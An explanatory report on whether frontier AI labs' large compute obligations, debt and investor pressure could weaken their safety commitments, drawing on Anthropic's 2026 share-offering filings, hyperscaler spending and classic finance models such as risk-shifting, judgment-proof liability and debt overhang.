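# How Sunk Capital in AI Compute Could Affect Safety Commitments and Regulation

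## Sunk capital, fixed obligations and safety commitments

Companies that build advanced AI need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or "compute", meaning specialised chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. They pay for much of it years ahead. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, often rent their compute from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Frontier labs have also publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, and most have promised to hold a model back if the tests go badly.

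These promises can conflict with a lab's financial commitments. Suppose a lab has signed a five-year contract for compute. In the second year, its testers find that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the lab's own policy calls for better safeguards before release. Building them will take three months, during which the lab must keep paying for the chips while customers wait and investors expect a launch. These financial pressures could make the lab less likely to wait, make it more likely to wait, or hardly matter compared with the fear that a rival will launch first.

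In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, and it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

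So a lab with very large bills did wait, but it is harder to say how much it gave up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that with other research continuing, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use the same chips for the later stages of training, in which case few chips would have stood idle.

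### Why textbooks ignore sunk costs

A sunk cost is money a company has spent and cannot get back, whatever it decides next. Economists teach that it should not affect the next decision, because it is the same under every option.

An invented example shows why sunk costs don't change which option is better. A lab has spent $900 million training a model, and its testers then find a flaw. If the lab releases the model now, it expects $500 million in revenue and $200 million in later costs from misuse, lawsuits and repairs, which leaves $300 million. If it waits three months and spends $50 million on safeguards, it expects $450 million in revenue and $20 million in later costs, which leaves $380 million. Waiting is better by $80 million. Subtracting the $900 million from both options leaves the lab $600 million down if it releases and $520 million down if it waits, so waiting is still better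 by $80 million. In symbols, if *R* is the future net gain from releasing, *W* the future net gain from waiting and *S* the sunk cost, the lab compares *R* − *S* with *W* − *S*, and *S* cancels.

People often let money they have already spent sway their decisions. An executive who has staked a career on a $900 million project may badly want something to show for it. But heavy past spending can also lead a rational company to continue, because the spending leaves it with assets. A lab that owns its chips outright can start another training run for little more than the cost of power and staff, while a lab without chips would have to buy them first. For a rational lab, the past spending matters only because it made the next run cheaper.

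### Money spent, payments owed, debt and expectations

The phrase "sunk capital" lumps together several things that affect a company's decisions in different ways. Only money already spent is sunk in the textbook sense. As just described, it affects decisions because people are reluctant to write off a loss and because it leaves behind cheap capacity.

Unlike sunk capital, which is already spent, a fixed obligation is a future payment that a company owes whether or not business goes well, such as rent or debt service. In AI it often takes the form of a take-or-pay contract, which requires a minimum payment even if the buyer uses less than it ordered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes Anthropic's commitments of this kind to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money regardless of use, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver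 the capacity, so a late data centre opening also delays the payments.

Suppose the lab in the example owes $100 million in rent for the three months. It owes this whether or not it waits, so the rent comes off both options and waiting is still worth more, at $280 million against $200 million. Like the sunk cost, the rent doesn't change which option is worth more. But a fixed obligation can still affect the decision if the lab lacks the cash to pay on time. If it has $60 million in the bank and nobody will lend it more, three months without revenue from the new model may mean a missed payment, and the lab could then not afford to wait.

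That squeeze depends on how steady the lab's income is. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whatever happens, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors in its prospectus, the disclosure document for a share sale, that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has tried to make its revenue more predictable by offering customers discounts in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Some announced compute deals are also less binding. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, noted before the prospectus appeared that either side could end Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, though an emergency move to other suppliers would cost an estimated $3 billion to $5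 billion.

A company with debt has lenders, who can take it to court or seize its assets. Leverage is a company's debts and similar obligations relative to the value of its assets. A company with $10 billion of data centres and $8 billion of debt has high leverage. If the data centres lose a quarter of their value, it owes more than it owns. A company is in financial distress when it may be unable to meet its obligations. Distress can change what owners and managers want, since they may have little left to lose.

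A lab can have large obligations without being in financial distress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, put the company's funds at $131 billion. EconoTimes reported that the company had $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A lab in that position can pay its rent through a six-week delay. A smaller company that borrowed to buy its chips might not be able to make its payments through the same delay, even if it owed far less.

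Investors' expectations are not contractual obligations, so a shareholder cannot demand a refund because a model came out late. But a falling share price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees who hold stock, and at many companies disappointed shareholders can vote out the board. Anthropic has limited its shareholders' power to do this. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees generally elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. Under the same structure, the law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

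Investors may not object to caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the company disclosed its delay. But that covers only one morning, and investors may have been reacting to other announcements in the same essay. They might react very differently to a delay of a year.

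### What frontier labs have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, secure, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Most labs gather their commitments into a single policy, usually built around capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it posed a severe risk. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Crossing a threshold calls for safeguards. For this one, Anthropic lists filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, continual attempts to break the model's defences, and security against theft of its weights. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety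 Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

Promises to delay a model can come with strict conditions. Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, defines "highly capable" models as roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model as needed if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

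Most of the people who apply and amend these policies work for the labs or sit on their boards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. METR found that at OpenAI the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision on release after advice from an internal safety group. An executive who must fund idle chips may therefore also judge whether a commitment to delay applies.

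Most of these commitments are voluntary in that the labs choose their own thresholds and safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 has made them somewhat firmer by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but the company still decides much of what goes in it. A lab that finds a promise too expensive can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about temporary slowdowns at the labs. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing", meaning deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, but saw only ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay looks like another ad hoc decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented it as a higher standard that the company had recently decided to set itself.

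### Booms and busts

In an overinvestment boom, companies with easy access to money build more capacity than they can sell at prices that cover its cost. A bust follows when investors lower their expectations. Funding dries up, assets lose value and the weaker companies default. Investors have been through this with other technologies. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the prospectus, as a type of document, to the railway manias.

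A bust can ruin investors while the technology goes on to succeed, because an asset that was a bad purchase may still be worth using. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $400 million a year to run. Its owner needs $2.4 billion a year in rent to break even, but a glut of capacity drives the rent down to $1 billion. The owner will never recover the $10 billion, but it is still better off keeping the machines on, because each year's rent exceeds the running costs by $600 million. If the owner has borrowed heavily, it may default, and a buyer may pick up the data centre for $2 billion. Over five years that buyer takes in $3 billion after running costs, a profit of $1 billion. The original investors and lenders have lost $8 billion between them, while customers, including AI developers, have cheaper computing than before.

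A bust would therefore not necessarily slow AI down, but it could leave some labs in financial distress and transfer their computing power to others.

### Three positions and the facts that divide them

One view is that sunk capital weakens safety, because a lab with bills to pay and investors to satisfy will test less, interpret its safety commitments loosely and release sooner. Another is that a company with more to lose will take more care to avoid an accident or scandal that would destroy it. A third is that rivalry matters more than either effect, and that labs within a few months of each other would rush just as much if their compute had been free.

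These views can sit together in one head. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that responsible practices help it recruit. Much of the disagreement turns on facts that someone could in principle check:

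- **What does waiting cost?** A lab that can move its chips from training to serving customers loses less by a delay. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so a full halt to research would leave a lot of capacity in search of other work.
- **Who pays for an accident?** An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed legal liability, tighter regulation and lost business trust among the costs to investors. But Anthropic has also warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. Beyond what the company itself can pay, the loss falls on other people.
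- **Can investors recognise a careful lab before anything goes wrong?** If they can't, they have no way to reward it.
- **Do companies under financial strain cut back on safety?** Other industries have long records of both debts and accidents.
- **Do labs with similar rivals but different finances behave differently?** If cash-rich and heavily indebted labs loosen their commitments at about the same time, rivalry is the likelier explanation.

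## How much has been spent and promised for AI compute, and who owes it

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build and own much of the world's AI computing capacity, so they bear most of the sunk costs. The labs that rent from them mainly have fixed obligations.

### What the largest companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In October 2026 the four companies expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion that year, according to forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had expected about $640 billion. The October range is slightly below July's, which went up to $745 billion, because Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion when its suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

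Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the growth, and Amazon spent only $128 billion in all of 2025.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. When it turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Free cash flow was negative at three of the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, according to a survey of their results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

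| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Companies define these measures a little differently, so the comparison is rough. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow that quarter, and Meta's was about 106%. Amazon's retail business is seasonal, so its results are easier to interpret over a full year. For the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, which implies capital expenditure of about 125% of operating cash flow.

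Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter. A company that buys a server pays for it at once but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the machine. Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of such costs in the quarter and spent $51.4 billion on new property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It raised $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Together these far exceeded the quarter's shortfall, but Alphabet's plan for 2026 implies another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital expenditure in the last three months of the year.

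The credit rating agency S&P forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and may not recover until 2029, 王 reports. This does not make the spending a mistake. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Amazon's cloud business grew 39%, but much of that growth depends on a few AI labs being able to pay their bills.

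### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments give the most detailed public account of a frontier lab's obligations. The company expects $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion to come due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, EconoTimes reported. Amodei has said the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It loses customers to rivals if it arranges too little, but may be unable to pay if it arranges too much, so he said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

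The firmest promises are Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts with three hyperscalers. According to Sean's account of the amended filing, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Spread evenly over their terms, the contracts cost about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

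Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are much easier to end. They run into 2029 and could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery the bill is about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would pay roughly $9.3 billion during the notice period. The arrangement has grown quickly since May, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put it at $1.25 billion a month.

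Other commitments may never take effect. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it could be cancelled or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a facility. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027, so Anthropic's bills for the coming year are mostly firm.

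### Why the reported totals differ

News reports have given very different figures for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including SpaceX, Lambda and Nscale |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
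| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the November amendment |
| About $1.03–1.05 trillion | The same, plus a further order for Google's chips |

The $475 billion and $750 billion are Kahn's figures from the first version of the prospectus. The last row adds $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that order out of its table of obligations because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Amendments changed the numbers, raising the minimum owed to Google from about $114.5 billion in October's first filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

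Contracts are harder to separate from announcements at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was giving investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. The figures cover different periods, but such a large revision means OpenAI was probably not bound by contract to spend the full $1.4 trillion. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI began in September 2025 as a letter of intent, which did not oblige Nvidia to invest the full amount.

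### Whether Anthropic can pay

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had since received $91.6 billion, before fees, from a public offering of shares and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. The September balance and the two sales total $249.5 billion, about three and a half times the compute and other obligations due in the following year. The company would also have to pay salaries and other costs from this money.

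The later years depend on revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, but its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% to $9.86 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute took 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Much of the increase came from $5.0 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

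Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. In June 2026, those customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Anthropic also estimates that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcing the policy more strictly could therefore make its compute bills harder to cover.

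### Suppliers that finance their customers

Several of the companies that Anthropic pays also invest in it. The seven buyers in the private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips, sell computing capacity or do both. Critics call such arrangements circular financing. A supplier invests in a lab, the lab uses the money to buy from the supplier, and the supplier books the purchase as revenue. The sale is real, but it may lead outsiders to overestimate how much demand there would be without the supplier's investment.

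Google and Amazon have attached conditions to some of their funding for Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, Zinner reports. Access to the extra money depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google can defer some of it if Anthropic falls short. A delayed model could therefore reduce the lab's financing as well as its sales. The targets have not constrained Anthropic much so far, since it has historically exceeded them and had drawn none of the extra money by the end of June. Amazon's extra funding of up to $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute milestones.

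Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it money for the rent. The loans can reach $42 billion and carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, compounded yearly, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would become a debt of about $1.54 billion.

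Most of Anthropic's spending power comes from sources other than circular financing. The $26.0 billion share sale is less than 3% of what the company has promised to pay, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue is already about two-thirds the size of the sale. The more serious problem is that circular financing ties the companies' losses together. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would lose a large customer and its Anthropic shares would fall in value at the same time. Amazon has already benefited from the reverse, as its profit in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of gains on its investment in Anthropic.

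### Loans against chips

Newer cloud companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. They lack a hyperscaler's profits from advertising, software or shopping, so lenders want collateral, which can be the chips. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in 2023. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them or rent them out.

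Chips are risky collateral because they lose value quickly. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with an $800 million loan and repays $160 million a year, while the chips lose $250 million of value a year. After two years the chips are worth $500 million and the company owes $480 million, so selling the chips would just repay the loan. After three years they are worth $250 million and the company owes $320 million. The lender then depends on the neocloud's customer to keep paying rent, so it is in effect lending to that customer.

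A lab can also get chips through a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that owns one set of assets and has its own debts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging before the prospectus appeared. Investors would lend to the special-purpose company, which would buy Google's chips, lease them to Anthropic, and use the rent to repay the loans. The debt would consist of $31 billion of senior notes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes, which absorb losses first. Broadcom would support the senior notes if the chips were worth less than expected.

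The reported aim was to keep this debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic would still have to pay the rent. A lab with little conventional debt can therefore still owe large payments that it cannot postpone without defaulting, and its ratio of loans to assets can understate the pressure it is under.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

If businesses bought much less AI than Anthropic had planned for, Anthropic's shareholders would suffer first, since the company would still owe its minimum payments and would have to cover them from its savings. It could save money by cancelling its SpaceX contracts, which are easier to cancel than those with its other suppliers. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. SpaceX could therefore lose about a third of its revenue with three months'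 notice.

The hyperscalers have firmer contracts, but the value of those contracts depends on whether customers can pay. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion in unfilled orders at Amazon's cloud business. If Anthropic defaulted, Amazon could rent the machines to others, though probably for less if the whole market were weak. Amazon's shareholders would bear that loss well before its bondholders did, because the rest of the business would keep earning money to service the debt.

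A neocloud has much less money to draw on, so if it lost one large customer, it might be unable to make its loan payments, and its owners could lose everything. Its lenders would take over its chips while prices were falling, because other owners would also be trying to sell or rent theirs. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors, so part of the loss would fall on people who never chose to invest in AI.

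Chip makers would already have been paid for the chips they had delivered, but they would lose future orders, and those that had invested in their customers would also lose money on those shares. Broadcom would in some ways be the most exposed of Anthropic's chip suppliers, because it would be owed rent, loan repayments and possibly support for the special-purpose company's notes.

### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

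By late October some investors were becoming less willing to fund the expansion. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after it reported its results, its largest one-day fall as a public company, and Amazon's fell about 7% in after-hours trading. A few days earlier Elon Musk had written that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. He expected many neoclouds to fail or merge, but he had a reason to describe their prospects as bleak, because SpaceX, which he runs, competes with them for customers.

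In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. If that finance became unavailable or more expensive, the suppliers might deliver late, deliver less or ask for more money. Anthropic would then not have to pay some of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments, but it would also lack capacity it had been counting on. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that this would leave the company more dependent on SpaceX, which can itself withdraw.

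The strongest borrowers and at least one lab could still raise money easily. In mid-November Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but it increased the number on offer and sold them at $83. Investors were evidently distinguishing between companies with fast-growing revenue and companies that had little besides chips and debt. That distinction would make a general collapse less likely but leave the weaker suppliers in serious trouble.

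### How much of the money is really sunk

Money spent on an asset is sunk only to the extent that the owner can't sell or reuse it. Land, buildings and grid connections hold their value best. A data centre can house several generations of chips, and where electricity is scarce, a site with a working connection may be valuable to businesses outside AI. But a building designed for very dense, liquid-cooled machines will need expensive changes before most of those businesses can use it.

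Chips are closer to being sunk. They have few uses outside AI and similar heavy computing, and newer chips soon do the same work with less electricity. Companies disagree about how long they last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half. These assumptions greatly affect reported profits. A company that buys $60 billion of servers deducts $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years and $20 billion a year if it expects three, though it has paid the same cash either way.

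Resale helps a single owner more than it helps the industry. If one lab fails while others are short of compute, its chips will sell at a good price. But if every lab needs less compute, most of the likely buyers will be trying to sell too. Lenders can therefore find that chips they could easily have resold in a boom are nearly worthless as security in a bust.

Labs that rent can avoid some of this risk by committing in stages. For the dedicated facilities where it leases chips, Anthropic secures data centre space early and commits to chips only once it knows more about what it will need. Google and Meta, which develop frontier models and own their machines, have less rent to pay during a delay but more money tied up in chips that age whether or not they are used.

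## The case that sunk capital weakens safety

Those who worry that heavy spending will make AI companies careless tend to stress different problems. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports critics' view that the rewards for faster progress will always outweigh calls for caution. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that frontier labs must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. The AI Now Institute, in *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, warns that circular deals can distort companies' decisions, although it is mainly concerned with people's savings and pensions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI startups under intense pressure to raise revenue neglect research on rare catastrophes.

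These writers focus mostly on what companies owe and what investors expect, and less on money already spent. Older research in finance, law and psychology gives some reasons to take their concerns seriously.

### Gambling with creditors' money

Risk-shifting means choosing riskier projects because owners keep the gains while creditors or outsiders bear much of the loss. It happens because a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives the classic account.

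Suppose a firm owes its creditors 90. Under a safe plan the firm will be worth 100 for certain. Under a gamble it will be worth either 140 or 40, with equal chances.

| | Firm's value | Creditors get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds | 140 | 90 | 50 |
| Gamble fails | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 90 | 65 | 25 |

The gamble reduces total value by 10 on average, but the owners prefer it because it raises their expected gain from 10 to 25. The creditors can expect 25 less.

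A lab close to default might gamble by releasing a model before its testers have finished. If nothing goes wrong, the revenue saves the lab. If the model causes a disaster, the lab fails, but it might have failed anyway, and most of the extra losses fall on its suppliers, its lenders and the people the model harms.

A lab can end up in this position without borrowing from a bank. A take-or-pay contract gives the cloud company a fixed claim on the lab's future income, much like a lender's. The cloud company gets only the agreed price however well the lab does, and it loses the remaining payments if the lab collapses. The sums in the table are the same if the cloud company replaces the creditors.

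The comparison with debt isn't exact, though. A lender has already handed over its money, while a cloud company can sell undelivered capacity to another customer and lose only the difference in price. Labs can also escape some of their commitments, such as the conditional or cancellable ones that make up nearly a quarter of Anthropic's total.

Owners might also shift risk onto taxpayers if they expected the government to rescue them. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company's investments might need a government loan guarantee, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. Friar later said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Sacks said he opposed bailing out individual AI companies. Even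 without a promised rescue, a lab could be tempted to shift risk onto taxpayers if it thought one was fairly likely.

Cash removes much of the temptation to gamble. If the firm in the example had another 60 in the bank, the safe plan would leave the owners with 70 after paying the creditors, while the gamble would leave them with either 110 or 10, an average of 60. They would choose the safe plan, because the firm could pay its creditors even after a bad result and the owners would bear the whole loss. Anthropic, with roughly $250 billion after its share sales, looks much more like the firm with the extra cash, at least for the next year or two. A neocloud that bought its chips on credit looks more like the original firm, but neoclouds don't decide when to release frontier models.

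The people in charge of a lab may also think differently from the owners in the example. Founders who have put most of their wealth and reputation into a single company have more to fear from a gamble than an investor with small stakes in a hundred companies. At Anthropic, the founders' voting control makes it hard for impatient shareholders to push them into one. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and reads Anthropic's rules as letting the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees agree. The same control means that very few people could stop the founders if they decided to gamble themselves.

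### Harms too large for the company to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed why such companies take too little care. Someone with $30,000 will treat the risk of a $100,000 liability just like the risk of a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything they have in both cases. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but would not build it if it had to pay for all the damage.

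In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would cause harm *L*, society does best when the company minimises the total cost of care and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

But a company with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *A*. If it cares only about its average financial result, it minimises this instead:

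*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

It therefore stops spending on care too early, and the gap grows as *L* grows relative to *A*.

Suppose a lab has assets of $200 billion and its next model has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $2 trillion in damage. A $1 billion safeguard would lower the chance to 0.4%, reducing the expected harm by $4 billion, so it is well worth having. But the lab can't pay out more than its assets, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected payment only from $1.2 billion to $0.8 billion, a saving of $400 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

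Heavy investment can make this worse by reducing what victims of a catastrophe could collect. Lenders who hold a lab's chips as collateral can usually claim them before victims get anything. Even chips the lab owns outright may sell for little if the catastrophe has scared buyers away from AI.

Insurance is the usual remedy, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to check its customers' precautions. But insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most around $20 billion for one company, a hundredth of the catastrophe in the example. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full coverage for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victim would otherwise have borne.

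Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks AI poses to the company's shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. That omission is to be expected in a document written for investors. But a lab that considered only its shareholders' risks when making safety decisions would be making the mistake Shavell describes, on a very large scale.

The example assumes that the lab is liable for any catastrophe it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a lab that took proper care would owe nothing. If a court would regard the $1 billion safeguard as proper care, installing it would eliminate the lab's expected liability of $1.2 billion, so the lab would install it. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is therefore milder under negligence, though it doesn't disappear for companies with very few assets. For frontier AI, this advantage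 also depends on courts being able to say what proper care is, when developers themselves disagree about which safeguards work.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommended compulsory insurance partly because AI developers would be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A year later Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that other problems mattered at least as much as this one. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each easily pay a $20 billion bill. Several startups could not, although Trout was writing before Anthropic raised most of its current cash. Trout also objected that the standard model counts only a company's current assets and leaves out future profits and everything executives care about besides money. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion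 in cash in case of an accident.

That seems right for accidents costing tens of billions of dollars. It is less reassuring for a catastrophe costing trillions, which could exceed a lab's future profits as well as its current assets.

### Worthwhile safety work that owners won't fund

Debt can also discourage a company from making good investments, a problem economists now call debt overhang. Stewart Myers explained it in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977).

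Suppose a firm owes 100, and next year its assets will be worth either 60 or 140, with equal chances. Its owners could put in 20 now to improve its security, which would add 30 to the firm's value in both cases. The investment is worth making. But in the bad case the firm would be worth 90 instead of 60, which is still less than it owes, so the creditors would get all of the improvement. The owners would gain 30 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 15, so they won't spend the 20.

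Much safety work is even less attractive to owners, because it mainly benefits people who are neither owners nor creditors. Suppose the same 20 paid for research worth 200 to the public and 10 to the firm. The owners would refuse even if the firm had no debt. With the debt, they could expect to gain only 5. So debt makes owners more reluctant to fund such research, but paying it off wouldn't be enough to change their decision.

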